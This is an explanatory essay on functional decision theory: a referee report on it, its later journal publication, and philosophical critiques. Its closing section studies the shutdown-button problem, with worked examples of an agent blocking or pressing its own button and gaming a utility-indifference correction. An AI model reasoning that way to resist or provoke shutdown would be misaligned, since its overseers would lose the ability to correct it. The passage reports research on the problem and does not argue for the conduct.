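### The verdict and the four standards

Schwarz recommended that the journal accept a resubmission with major revisions, but the editors rejected the paper because it had already gone through one round of revisions and still had serious problems. Schwarz normally keeps his reports private. He published this one because Yudkowsky and Soares were well known outside academia and he wanted to explain why FDT had trouble gaining ground in academic philosophy. He also wanted to explain, as a separate point, why he thought FDT was wrong.

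He gave four standards for publication: a paper should make a significant point, be clearly written, place itself correctly in the existing literature, and support its main claims with coherent arguments. He thought "Functional Decision Theory" met only the first. He said his disagreement with the paper was no reason to reject it, since "I'm rarely convinced by arguments I read in published papers."

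### What a follower of FDT has to suppose

The first complaint in the report was that the paper seemed to define FDT in two ways. In a common version of CDT, the value of an act depends on what would happen if the agent chose it. For much of the paper, Yudkowsky and Soares appeared to accept this and to disagree with CDT only about what would happen. Schwarz thought this committed them to an odd claim about ordinary English. Suppose that B is transparent and empty. The natural answer to what you would get if you took only B is an empty box, but their answer seemed to be a million dollars. The long-run winnings of one-boxers cannot settle which answer is right, because the question is what an English sentence means. He accepted that if the predictor is very reliable, one can also read the sentence as allowing the past to vary with the act.

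Elsewhere in the paper, the agent supposes that FDT outputs a certain choice, which is different from supposing that she makes it, as the blackmail case shows. If FDT outputs "refuse", the blackmailer probably never writes and the agent has nothing to refuse. But it is trivially true that if she refused, she would refuse. Schwarz advised dropping the claims about what would happen if the agent acted, and defining everything in terms of FDT's output. The public preprint has the same fault. Its general formula for expected utility refers to a scenario in which the agent carries out the act, while its formula for FDT sets the function's output. Rewriting could have fixed this.

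The second complaint was harder to answer. It is mathematically impossible for a function that returns "one box" to return "two boxes", so asking what would happen if it did poses what philosophers call a counterpossible. Schwarz knew of no good model of how to reason about counterpossibles, and he had three specific worries.

One came from proofs by contradiction, in which a mathematician supposes, for example, that there is a largest prime number and derives an absurdity. Whatever follows from the supposition counts as true under it. But everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. If FDT in fact returns "one box", then the supposition that it returns "two boxes" implies both that B is empty and that B holds a million, so an agent could not use it to compare her options.

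Another worry was that the supposition could make an agent's probabilities break the standard rules. She presumably remains certain of basic arithmetic, which may entail that the supposition is false. In that case, she would be certain of some statements but not of what follows from them. The remaining worry was that supposing a different output for one problem might also mean supposing different outputs for others. People are fairly good at supposing that one event had gone differently, but FDT's output has no time or place. An agent might therefore choose an act in one problem because of the benefits of a different act in another.

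Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge the gap and call it "the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT". Their formal version avoids it by taking the diagram of what depends on what as given, and they say that how to construct this diagram is perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. But they consider the difficulty technical, since mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its denial is probably a contradiction. They add that an agent doesn't need a general theory, only answers to narrow questions such as how a predictor's guess would change.

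The comparison with mathematicians only partly works, because nobody knows whether the twin prime conjecture is true. A follower of FDT who understands Newcomb's problem is nearly certain that her function returns "one box", so to evaluate taking both boxes she has to suppose something she believes is both false and impossible. MIRI's work on logical uncertainty, which is about unsettled claims, did not solve this problem. Yudkowsky and Soares write that they lacked a definition of conditional probability that works for false logical sentences.

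Schwarz asked why "Functional Decision Theory" needs an impossible supposition at all. An agent could instead suppose that she is the kind of person who chooses A in this problem, which is an ordinary possibility. He guessed that there was a reason and complained that the paper didn't give it. The reason may be the prisoner's dilemma between two copies of an agent. If one copy had been a different kind of person, the other would still be running the old program, so this supposition would give neither a reason to cooperate.

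### Joyce's representation theorem

A representation theorem proves that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions of rationality ranks her options exactly as if she had given each outcome a probability and a utility, then ranked the options by expected utility, the probability-weighted average of those utilities. One such condition is that someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water also prefers tea to water. Decision theorists value these theorems because they support the rule of maximising expected utility without appealing to intuitions about strange cases.

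In 1999, the philosopher James Joyce proved a representation theorem that covers both causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT). In his treatment, the two theories value options in the same way but differ in how an agent supposes that she has acted. Yudkowsky and Soares describe FDT as a third way of supposing, and conclude that Joyce's theorem applies to it too.

Schwarz doubted this, because FDT appears to break the theorem's first two conditions. Joyce requires that an agent's probabilities remain coherent under a supposition, and counterpossibles seem to make them incoherent. He also requires that an act be certain on the supposition that the agent performs it. But the blackmailer mistakenly sends letters to only 0.09 per cent of the people who would refuse, so if we suppose that FDT outputs "refuse", the agent has only a 0.09 per cent chance of getting a letter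 and actually refusing. Schwarz did not think the paper needed a representation theorem, but he mentioned the problem because Yudkowsky and Soares had claimed to have one.

### What it means to outperform a rival

The main argument for FDT is that its followers end up richer. Yudkowsky and Soares claim this only for "fair" problems, because someone could always decide to punish followers of FDT. In a fair problem, the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in that problem. Newcomb's problem is fair by this standard because the predictor cares about what people choose, not how they reach the decision.

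In his fourth complaint, Schwarz asked what "depends" means here. If it means that behaviour is evidence of the outcome, EDT will often do better than FDT. If it means that different behaviour would lead to a different outcome, a defender of CDT can reply that Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the outcome also depends on what is in box B, which the agent doesn't control. Schwarz could vaguely see a reading on which followers of FDT do better in many fair problems, but he thought it was tailored to FDT. He wanted a criterion that someone who didn't already accept FDT could use.

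The authors had no principled criterion for fairness either. They describe a game in which someone keeps a copy of an FDT follower and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The original FDT follower always loses and a CDT follower may win, although the rules mention only behaviour. The authors find the game intuitively unfair, but say they don't know how to define fairness in a principled way that excludes it.

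Judging a decision theory by its results is a respectable position in philosophy. Greene's *Success-First Decision Theories* (2018) defends it by comparing decision theorists with scientists who test medicines, varying one thing and holding everything else fixed. In Newcomb's problem, if the experiment varies the act and holds the prediction fixed, two-boxing wins by $1,000. If it varies the person's decision theory, the prediction varies too, and theories that require one-boxing win by a wide margin. On this account, the dispute is about which experiment matters. Greene favours testing theories, and his chapter appeared in a Cambridge University Press volume on Newcomb's problem, so the idea alone probably did not keep Yudkowsky and Soares's paper out of the journal.

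### Earlier theories and errors about the rivals

Schwarz also found that the paper left out the two theories closest to FDT. One is in David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986). As Duncan MacIntosh explains in *Two Gauthiers?*, Gauthier argued that it is rational to acquire a disposition to act morally towards people who share it, because this gives one the highest utility that one can realistically get from dealing with them. He also argued that it is then rational to act on the disposition, even when breaking an agreement would bring more utility. The other theory is in Justin Fisher's *Disposition-Based Decision Theory*, which identifies problems in Gauthier's version and develops a more defensible one. Fisher thought that intuitions about cases gave no strong reason to prefer either his theory or CDT, and argued instead that his better serves the purposes for which people actually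 use the notion of rationality.

In the preprint, Yudkowsky and Soares list a 1994 article by Gauthier among works with "ideas reminiscent of FDT", but they do not discuss it, and they mention neither his 1986 book nor Fisher. A comparison could have helped them, because FDT does differ from these theories. Gauthier evaluates one person's disposition, while a follower of FDT also takes into account what her twin or any other follower would do.

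The last complaint was that the criticisms of CDT and EDT were mostly unoriginal, superficial or wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares had argued against EDT using cases like the one about smoking. Schwarz replied that Arif Ahmed and Huw Price, who both defend EDT, had convincingly argued that such cases would have to be very unusual. In the preprint, Yudkowsky and Soares more or less agree, and recommend that philosophers abandon the smoking case. They offer a replacement in which a truthful predictor writes to a homeowner who may have termites. The predictor sends the letter only if she has no termites and will pay $1,000, or has termites and will not pay. A follower of EDT pays because, once she has the letter, paying proves that she has no termites, even though it has no effect on whether she has them.

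Schwarz also found two plain mistakes. The first was the repeated statement that under EDT, someone who is certain she will do A must do A. He guessed that the paper treated the value of any alternative as undefined, because it has probability zero, and then counted every number as greater than an undefined one. Many theorists reject the first step, and he could not see why anyone would accept the second. The second mistake was the claim that CDT also requires impossible suppositions, because the agent imagines a different act while her decision function stays the same. Schwarz answered that when we imagine someone taking one box, we imagine that her function returned that choice. "Functional Decision Theory" considered only Pearl's version of CDT, which he thought sketchy compared with the many detailed versions it ignored.

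### Why Schwarz thinks FDT is wrong

None of this shows that FDT is false. Schwarz gave his reasons for rejecting it separately, and he thinks its recommendations are "insane". Suppose you can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and you are certain never to face such a choice again. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay. A follower of FDT refuses, because people who refuse rarely get blackmailed. "How is that even relevant?" Schwarz asked. "You are being blackmailed." He conceded that this was not much of an objection, since neither side could prove its judgement from neutral premises.

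Defenders of FDT replied in the comments and on LessWrong. One wrote that the example is impossible, because a blackmailer who can predict behaviour would never approach someone who would refuse. Schwarz answered that he meant a very reliable blackmailer, not an infallible one. Another defender argued that what you would do in a situation can affect the outcome even if the situation never arises, and that a person who refuses is very probably a hypothetical version of herself. Schwarz was sure that he was real and that no choice of his could make him hypothetical.

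A third defender pointed out that a follower of FDT pays a fallible blackmailer if the demand is small enough. This is correct, and it makes the example more extreme than it looks. If ruin costs $1,000,000 and the demand is $1, she refuses only if the blackmailer has less than a one-in-a-million chance of wrongly targeting someone who would refuse. Schwarz needed only one possible case, and such a blackmailer is possible, but intuitions about ordinary blackmail may not be a good guide to that case.

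Among people who have already received the letter, those who follow CDT lose less, but over a whole life, followers of FDT may do better because they get fewer letters. Schwarz agreed that an engineer who wanted to build a successful agent should take this into account, but said the best design would depend on the world the agent lived in.

Schwarz developed the point in a later post, *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*. He describes a demon who puts a million dollars in the opaque box only for people who would take both boxes in Newcomb's original problem. Everyone should take both boxes from this demon. Those who would two-box in the original get $1,001,000, and those who would one-box get $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares had already set aside a nearly identical example as unfair because it punishes people for what they would do in a different problem. Schwarz sees no relevant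 difference between the demon and Newcomb's predictor, since both reward a disposition. One reader replied that people often trust others on the basis of their character, which resembles Newcomb's problem, while demons like this one are rare. If this is true, it is a reason to build agents that follow FDT, even if Schwarz is right that the two problems are equally fair.

Schwarz thinks an engineer would do better to change what the agent cares about. In his version of the prisoner's dilemma, two clones each get one year in prison if both stay silent and five if both confess. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other gets ten. A selfish follower of CDT confesses. If she cares about her clone's sentence as much as her own, she looks at the total, which is two years if both stay silent and ten otherwise. Silence is then never worse than confessing and sometimes better, so under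 CDT she stays silent. Similarly, someone proud enough to prefer ruin to giving in would refuse to pay a blackmailer. A defender of FDT objected that this blurs the distinction between goals and strategies. The objection has some force, because the puzzle was about what a selfish agent should do, and Schwarz's solution makes her unselfish.

### The Procreation case

Schwarz devised one case to show that followers of FDT can have worse lives than followers of CDT. A man who follows FDT is deciding whether to have a child, and knows that it would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and also followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having a child, his father might not have had him. He would rather exist miserably than not exist, so he has the child. A follower of CDT in his place reasons that he already exists, so he doesn't have a child and lives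 happily.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a happy life is worth 100, a miserable one 20 and no life 0, and that there is a 90 per cent chance that he would not exist if FDT's output were "no child". For a follower of FDT, not having a child is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10 and having one is worth 20.

One reply is that the story contradicts itself. The son has a child to secure his own existence, but the father's existence did not depend on the choice in the same way, so he would have followed FDT and remained childless. Schwarz answered that the son only has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice, and that he was open to correction but would "have to see the proper application of FDT". Nobody in the exchange worked the case out formally, and it isn't clear that anyone could have, because that would require a diagram of how the father's choice depends on FDT's output, and Yudkowsky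 and Soares had left open how to construct one.

Another commenter called the comparison unfair because the two sons face different problems. The son who follows FDT has a father who shares his theory, and the son who follows CDT does not. If each father had shared his son's theory, the father who followed CDT would probably have had no children, and his happy son would not exist. This is a good reply to the claim that CDT does better in general. But Schwarz proposed the case because it seemed odd for a living man to accept a miserable life for the sake of an existence he already has, and that is still odd.

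### One referee's account

Schwarz wrote that the journal rejected the paper mainly because it was much less clear and accurate than it could have been, "not because Yudkowsky and Soares are outsiders" or because it broke obscure academic rules. Highly ranked philosophy journals accept under 5 per cent of submissions, but he thought this paper could probably have been published after a few more rounds of major revisions.

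This account, including the editors' reasons, comes from one referee, who does not name the journal. He strongly disagreed with the theory, which may make readers doubt his account, but he also recommended giving the authors another chance when he could have advised rejection. The manuscript he read differed from the preprint, since he quotes a definition of fairness that the preprint words differently.

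In 2022, replying to a commenter who had accused him of major mistakes, he added what he called an anecdotal reason for FDT's poor reception: the "hubris" with which people usually defended it. Open Philanthropy had made a similar remark about MIRI's manner in 2016. There are few other judgements to compare with his, because academic decision theorists had said little about FDT in public, as William MacAskill noted in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. Another paper on the theory, "Cheating Death in Damascus", passed review at a philosophy journal.

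## How the same theory was published in The Journal of Philosophy

Nate Soares wrote "Cheating Death in Damascus" with Benjamin Levinstein, an academic decision theorist then at Rutgers and the University of Illinois. They presented it in May 2017 at the Formal Epistemology Workshop in Seattle, a conference for philosophers who use mathematical methods to study belief and choice. MIRI announced in its *November 2019 Newsletter* that *The Journal of Philosophy* had accepted the paper, and noted that the journal had once come second in a vote on the quality of philosophy journals. The 30-page article came out in May 2020.

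Like the rejected paper, it defends FDT, but most of the argument consists of stories in which Death predicts where his victim will be.

### Death in Damascus

Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced the basic story in 1978, and *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein 2017) uses a version with numbers. Death tells a woman in Damascus that he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay, or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo. If they are in the same city tomorrow, she dies. Otherwise she survives, which is worth $1,000 to her. Death, a perfect predictor, chose his city yesterday by predicting hers, and he can't change it now.

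Under CDT, she treats Death's location as fixed, because nothing she does can affect it. But her best evidence about where he will be is what she expects to do. If she is 90 per cent sure that she will stay, she is 90 per cent sure that Death will be in Damascus. Staying is then worth 0.1 × $1,000 = $100 and fleeing is worth 0.9 × $1,000 − $1 = $899, so she should flee. But as she makes up her mind to flee, she becomes surer that Death will be in Aleppo, and staying starts to look better. She can't settle on either option and still think it is the best one.

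James Joyce, who defends CDT, proposed that she keep revising her expectations until neither option looks better. If s is the probability that she stays, staying is worth $1,000 × (1 − s) and fleeing is worth $1,000 × s − $1. The two are equal when s = 0.5005, where each appears to be worth $499.50. On Joyce's view she may then do either, including paying $1 to flee to Aleppo, although she knows that she will die whichever she picks.

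A follower of FDT stays in Damascus. When she imagines her decision procedure returning "flee", she also imagines Death predicting this and waiting in Aleppo, so fleeing would cost her a dollar without saving her life.

In the next case, from Arif Ahmed, the mistake costs more. Travel to Aleppo is now free, but a stranger offers to sell her a truly random coin for $1. Death can predict whether she will buy the coin but not how it will land. If she uses the coin to choose her city, she has an even chance of survival, worth 0.5 × $1,000 − $1 = $499. If she doesn't buy it, she will certainly die. Yet under the versions of CDT that Soares and Levinstein consider, she should not buy it. The apparent values of staying and fleeing always add up to $1,000, so at least one of them appears to be worth $500 or more, which is more than $499.

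In *On Dicing with Death*, an undergraduate dissertation at the London School of Economics, Lu defends CDT against this case. Lu thinks the story is incomplete without an explanation of how Death can foresee everything except the coin, and that such an explanation weakens the intuition in favour of buying the coin. Soares and Levinstein also allow that some other version of CDT might recommend buying it, so they devised a case intended as a counterexample to every standard version.

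### How the best option can look worst

In "Death on Olympus", the woman can go to Aleppo for free, stay in Damascus, or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. If she dies on the mountain, she gets to talk to the gods, which is worth $1,501 to her. Dying there is therefore worth a net $500, and surviving is worth −$1. The table gives the value of each choice for each place where Death might be.

| Her choice | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
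|---|---|---|---|
| Aleppo | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Olympus | −1 | −1 | 500 |

Olympus has the lowest number in every column. Philosophers say one option dominates another if it does better whatever the state of the world, so both cities dominate the mountain. If she follows CDT, she therefore goes to one of the cities, where Death is waiting, and gets nothing. If she follows FDT, she expects to meet Death wherever she goes, so she compares only the three outcomes in which they meet. These are worth 0, 0 and 500, so she climbs Olympus.

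Nobody thinks one should always avoid a dominated option. A student might reason that she will either pass or fail, and that in both cases she would rather not have studied. Her mistake is to treat the result as independent of whether she studies. In CDT, a state depends on a choice only through physical causation. In FDT, Death's location also depends on the agent's choice, because his prediction and her act both follow from the output of her decision procedure.

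Someone who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem could accept the result and say that Death was in fact on Olympus, so the climber would have got $1,000 instead of $500 by going anywhere else. But two-boxers can be confident in their choice as they make it, while anyone who picks a city on Olympus day knows that Death will be there. That probably makes this case more persuasive than Newcomb's problem.

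EDT recommends the same choices as FDT in all three stories, but Soares and Levinstein think the letter about termites refutes it. If p is the probability of termites, someone who would pay loses $1,000,000 × p + $1,000 on average, and someone who would refuse loses $1,000,000 × p, so paying is $1,000 worse whatever p is.

A last case in the paper, taken from Joyce, is awkward for the claim that followers of FDT do better. A woman can shoot a tyrant. Hitting him is worth 10 to her country, missing is worth −30, and not shooting is worth 0. One person in five has a brain lesion that makes people more likely to shoot and certain to miss. With Joyce's figures, two-thirds of those who shoot have the lesion, so shooting does more harm than good on average.

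Soares and Levinstein answer that a lesion cannot change what a fixed mathematical function returns, so it must act in some other way, such as by making some people shoot automatically. If FDT controls the woman's act, her chance of having the lesion is still one in five. Shooting is then worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2, so she shoots. They accept that people who shoot may do worse on average than people who don't, and attribute this to factors outside FDT's control. Defenders of CDT explain why two-boxers end up poorer in much the same way. Lu reports Joyce's reply that two-boxers do worse because they face worse options, not because they choose badly. Both sides excuse some bad results but disagree about which results an agent controls.

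### How the published paper differs from the rejected one

The journal's referee reports are not public, so its reasons for accepting the paper can only be inferred. A public manuscript of the journal version, which may differ in places from the printed text, has several changes from the paper Schwarz refereed.

The two papers differ most in what they ask readers to accept. Yudkowsky and Soares had asked readers to agree that it is rational to leave $1,000 in a transparent box and to refuse a blackmailer who could ruin them. Neither case appears in the manuscript of *Cheating Death in Damascus*. Levinstein and Soares rely on cases where they expect broad agreement, and say that intuitions about Newcomb's problem are too divided to count as evidence for FDT. A referee could reject FDT and still think that "Death on Olympus" was a useful new problem for CDT.

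They also leave out most of what makes FDT strange, which is how its followers treat what they observe. In a footnote to the manuscript, they say that their preferred version of FDT has "a few more important differences" from CDT, which "need not concern us here". In 2017 the same footnote had referred readers to Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT), in which an agent follows the plan that looked best before she observed anything. MIRI explained at the time that it meant FDT to be broader than UDT, with fewer philosophical commitments, and easier to explain. Its researchers tended to hold additional views that were further from the mainstream. The journal therefore accepted a defence of the more moderate part of the theory.

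Schwarz had complained that the rejected paper considered only one sketchy version of CDT. Levinstein and Soares cover more, discussing how Joyce and Frank Arntzenius handle unstable cases. They argue that "Death on Olympus" affects every standard version of CDT, and name one non-standard exception, by Wolfgang Spohn. They say little more than the rejected paper about FDT's predecessors. One sentence lists Spohn, Christopher Meacham and a 1994 article by Gauthier, and the 2017 reference list includes neither Fisher nor Gauthier's 1986 book. If the printed version is similar, the journal did not consider this omission serious enough to reject the paper.

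Both papers admit that FDT needs a theory of counterpossibles that nobody has. Levinstein and Soares add that it needs an account of when two algorithms are similar enough to vary together, and concede that without more work FDT will remain "underspecified in important respects". They leave this work for later because they think the answers are clear in the cases they chose. The abstract of *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) is more cautious than the 2017 abstract, since it says that EDT and CDT face "counterexamples" rather than "fatal counterexamples", but it is less open because it omits the sentence about the missing theory.

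The paper was most likely accepted because it made a smaller claim, contributed to an existing debate about unstable choices, and had a co-author who knew that debate. Luck may also have helped, since referees differ, and Schwarz thought even the rejected paper was publishable after a few more rounds of revision.

### The bomb and guaranteed payoffs

Publication did not settle whether FDT is right. In 2019, before the article appeared, the philosopher William MacAskill posted *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* on LessWrong. He had read a revised draft of "Cheating Death in Damascus", but aimed his objections mainly at Yudkowsky and Soares.

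In his best-known case, an agent must take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box is empty and costs $100 to take. The left-hand box is free, but it contains a bomb that will burn her to death. A long-dead predictor, who is wrong once in a trillion trillion cases, put the bomb there only because she predicted that the agent would take the right-hand box, and she left a note saying so. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face another predictor.

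Under both CDT and EDT, she pays the $100. A follower of FDT asks what her function should return. If it returns "right", she loses $100. If it returns "left", there is almost certainly no bomb, and she has one chance in a trillion trillion of burning. She therefore takes the left-hand box, even though she can see the bomb in it, unless burning to death is worse for her than losing $100 trillion trillion.

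MacAskill thought this broke one of the most basic constraints on any decision theory, which he called Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this constraint, someone who knows for certain what each of her options will bring should choose the one that brings the most utility.

A MIRI staff member who had edited "Cheating Death in Damascus" replied with a bet on a fair coin. If you win, a good predictor pays you $2, but only if it has predicted that you would pay when you lose. If you lose, you owe $1. If you are someone who pays, you make an average of 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50 a game, while someone who doesn't pay makes nothing. But once you have lost the toss, you know for certain what each choice will bring, so under Guaranteed Payoffs you should keep your dollar. Other commenters noted that, under the same principle, you shouldn't pay the driver in Parfit's desert case after reaching the city.

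The staff member compared MacAskill's argument to calling airline passengers morons because their plane crashed. The staff member argued that passengers should be judged by what they knew when they boarded, and that a person who would go left saves $100 in nearly every case. The comparison is imperfect, because passengers choose before they know about the crash, while the agent chooses after she has seen the bomb. The staff member conceded that considering situations one knows to be unreal "does need justification", and that the case for it had not been as compelling as it should be.

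MacAskill stipulates that the predictor worked by simulating the agent, but some commenters thought he had left out an important detail, which is whether the simulated agent also saw a bomb. If it did, then anyone who sees a bomb might be the simulation, whose choice determines what the real person will find. A selfish person might still go right, because only the real one can burn. One commenter concluded that UDT cannot represent this kind of selfishness, since its followers have to care about their copies as much as themselves. The commenter thought this would matter for a theory of human choice, but perhaps not for the design of an AI, which does not need selfish values.

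### When two processes run the same function

MacAskill's other main objection, aimed at FDT's central idea, is that a predictor can be reliable without running anything like the agent's decision procedure. If Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, the predictor could go by nationality. A follower of FDT would then seem to have no reason to leave the second box behind. MacAskill thought this removed much of the theory's appeal, because the intuition for taking one box never depended on how the predictor worked.

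Levinstein and Soares accept the conclusion. In the 2017 version, Death runs a copy of the woman's procedure. The manuscript of *Cheating Death in Damascus* extends the argument to any predictor whose prediction depends on what her procedure returns. If Death instead consults a reliable appointment book, its entry counts as depending on her procedure. A prediction based only on eye colour does not, so a blue-eyed follower of FDT should take both boxes even if 99 per cent of blue-eyed people do the same. The MIRI staff member drew the same line between features an agent controls by choosing and those she doesn't. Most readers could probably sort these examples, but the harder cases in between need the general account that Levinstein and Soares say they lack.

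MacAskill thought no such account could be entirely objective. He imagined a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one doesn't. It might be computing something different, or its makers might use the sign to mean "positive". The answer depends on how people read the display, so he thought there was no further fact about whether the two calculators run the same algorithm.

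One commenter replied that it is enough if the outputs of one can be translated into those of the other. MacAskill had foreseen that answers of this kind would count too many things as matches. Under some translation, part of the American economy might match the agent's algorithm, and she would then have to imagine the economy changing along with her choice. Abram Demski, who had commented on MacAskill's draft, agreed that this was one of the main obstacles, but he thought other theories needed a solution too. For instance, anyone who believes that suffering depends on which computation a brain performs has to say when a brain performs it.

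MacAskill concluded that without an account of this relation, FDT was less a new decision theory than "a promissory note". Demski answered that CDT has a similar gap, because its followers also take the diagram of causes as given. He admitted that it may be easier to explain how people learn about causes than how they learn about the relation FDT needs.

### Kocurek on impossible suppositions

Alexander Kocurek, a philosopher at the University of California, San Diego, who accepts CDT, gives a more technical assessment in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, a paper in the proceedings of the 24th Amsterdam Colloquium. He grants FDT's verdicts for the sake of argument and thinks that its need for counterpossibles is not fatal.

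Kocurek first argues that most people can follow FDT without supposing anything impossible. The number of planets could have been seven, although the number eight could not have been seven. In the same way, "whatever algorithm I use" could have returned a different choice, because I could have used a different algorithm. This supposition suits people, who rarely know which algorithm they use. He argues that it still leads to FDT's verdicts in Newcomb's problem, the smoking case and "Death in Damascus". He does not discuss the prisoner's dilemma between two copies, which is as much a problem for this proposal as for Schwarz's similar one.

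The difficulty returns for an agent that knows exactly which function it runs. Kocurek notes that MIRI originally wanted a theory for artificial agents, which might be able to read their own source code. For these agents he offers a second argument, which answers Schwarz's worry that impossible suppositions violate the rules of probability. If we suppose that A is both true and false, "A" and "not A" would each have probability 1, but their probabilities must add up to 1.

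Kocurek's solution is to separate two uses of "not". The theorist who states the rules uses the word in its standard sense, but an agent who supposes something impossible may be using it in another sense, in which case she does not break the theorist's rule. Similarly, people asked how many legs a dog would have if a tail were a leg can answer "five" by letting "leg" include tails, without imagining an impossible dog.

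This shows that an agent can have coherent probabilities under an impossible supposition, but it doesn't show which probabilities she should have. Kocurek says that only some reinterpretations are reasonable and that context determines which, but he also says that this is not a complete theory. His paper therefore makes FDT's main gap look more manageable but doesn't fill it.

### Other ways to present the theory

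Some sympathetic writers think MIRI made FDT harder to accept by presenting it as a finished improvement. *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* suggests that MIRI "mispositioned" the theory, and that MIRI might have interested more academic philosophers by presenting it as a source of new puzzles.

One of the puzzles concerns a population in which most people follow FDT or something like it and a few follow CDT. Random pairs play the prisoner's dilemma once, and nobody can tell which theory the other player follows. With the prison terms Schwarz used, and nine followers of FDT for every follower of CDT, the followers of FDT do best as a group by staying silent, and serve an average of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 years. The followers of CDT confess and serve an average of 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 years. They do better because the followers of FDT cooperate, which is hard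 to reconcile with the claim that followers of FDT end up better off. The post's writer, who had worked on these problems before mostly giving up decision theory, knew of no definitive solution to any of them.

The journal article goes partly in this direction by beginning with puzzles, but they are mostly puzzles for CDT and EDT, and it still presents FDT as the answer.

MacAskill preferred to keep CDT and apply it to more than acts. One can ask separately which act has the best effects and which kind of person it is best to be. In the prisoner's dilemma, confessing may be the right act even though it is better to be someone who stays silent, because other people treat such a person better. Demski objected that this only separates two questions that FDT's supporters deliberately join. They think the best kind of agent should also be the one that chooses the best acts.

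A forum post from July 2026 proposes a different separation, treating FDT as a theory of commitment rather than of rational choice. Most people agree that someone who could bind herself in advance to refuse a near-perfect blackmailer should do so. She could therefore make one general commitment now, to act in every situation as she would have wanted to bind herself to act. She would then behave like a follower of FDT, even in front of the bomb, but she would not have to claim that burning to death was the rational choice, only that she was keeping a commitment that had been worth making.

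If this is right, Schwarz and the defenders of FDT are partly answering different questions. Whether anyone could keep such a commitment with a live bomb in front of them is a question for psychology. The post did not fully endorse the proposal, and expressed doubt that one could avoid questions about changing the past for long. An agent who makes the commitment still has to work out what would happen if she met someone whose decision procedure was similar but not identical to hers, a problem that Levinstein and Soares had left to future work.

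## Shutdown and instrumental convergence as problems for decision theorists

Decision theorists can study two questions from the alignment literature in terms of ordinary probabilities and preferences: whether an agent with a goal will let people switch it off, and whether agents with very different goals would seek some of the same means, such as staying in operation, as the instrumental convergence thesis claims. Neither question requires a new theory of rational choice, whereas functional decision theory came to philosophers as a rival to theories they already held. *Philosophical Studies*, a refereed journal, has published several papers on the two questions since 2024.

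### The shutdown button

In October 2014 MIRI announced a "new problem area" with the paper *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), which appeared at an AAAI conference workshop in January 2015. Under the paper's definition, a corrigible agent tolerates or assists its makers' attempts to correct it. It lets its programmers alter it or turn it off, and it does not deceive them. It also repairs its safety measures when they break, or at least reports the fault, and builds only systems that are corrigible too.

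Soares and his co-authors study an agent with a shutdown button. They thought the button was a small model of correction in general, though they did not expect anyone to use their design in real machines. One utility function, which may contain mistakes, covers normal work, and another rewards shutting down. The obvious way to combine them is to use the first if nobody presses the button and the second if somebody does. The agent then shuts down as intended when someone presses the button, but its behavior before that is a problem.

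Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent expects a utility of 10 if it keeps running and 4 if it shuts down, and that there is an even chance that someone will press its shutdown button. Leaving the button alone has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7. If the agent can block the button with certainty but loses 1 unit of utility by doing so, blocking yields 10 − 1 = 9, so it blocks. The programmers might try to prevent this by raising the reward for shutting down. The table shows what happens if the agent can also press the button itself, again losing 1 unit.

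| Value of shutting down | Leave the button alone | Block it | Press it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 9 | 3 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 16 | 13 | 9 | 15 |

Soares and colleagues prove that the agent does best to block the button if the reward for shutting down is too low, and to press it if the reward is too high. The second case may be more dangerous, because an agent that can't reach its own button could do something harmful to make its programmers press it. In the example, the agent leaves the button alone only if shutting down is worth between 8 and 12. If interfering lowered the agent's utility by 0.1 instead of 1, the range would shrink to between 9.8 and 10.2, and the programmers would have to keep the reward within it as the agent's prospects changed.

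Stuart Armstrong, one of the co-authors, had a technique that adjusts the reward automatically. It adds a correction to the value of shutting down:

f(a) = E(U_N | not pressed; a) − E(U_S | pressed; a)

Here a is the agent's first action, U_N is the utility function for normal work, and U_S is the utility function for shutdown. Whatever the agent does, it expects the same utility whether or not the shutdown button is pressed, so it will not give up any utility to change the odds of a press. The paper calls this utility indifference and identifies two faults in it.

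One fault appears when the agent is waiting for a coin toss worth 10 on heads and nothing on tails. If the agent just watches, it expects 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button on tails. The button would then stay unpressed only if the coin had landed heads, so the expected value given no press would be 10. If the arm does press the button, the correction gives the agent the same 10. The agent therefore builds the arm, even though the arm cannot change how the coin lands. Soares and colleagues compared the mistake to one that critics attribute to evidential decision theory, which David Lewis had called "an irrational policy of managing the news". They thought a different kind of supposition might fix it.

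They thought the other fault was harder to fix. Suppose the agent writes software to run the heavy machinery on a building site. It could make the machines stop when someone presses the button, but it will not accept even the smallest inconvenience to do so, because the correction makes up for whatever it loses in a shutdown. A later formal treatment, *Human Control* (2023), builds this concern into its definitions by separating the agent's decision to obey from the shutdown itself, which happens only if any subagents have stopped as well.

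Soares and colleagues also rejected two simpler remedies. One was to make the agent unsure of its goals, as in the later off-switch game, but it might still resist correction if its programmers had made a mistake about how it should learn them. The other was to penalise deception, but the agent would still have a reason to look for forms of deception that the penalties didn't cover. They found no solution and suspected that one might require giving up utility maximisation.

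### Thornley's three theorems

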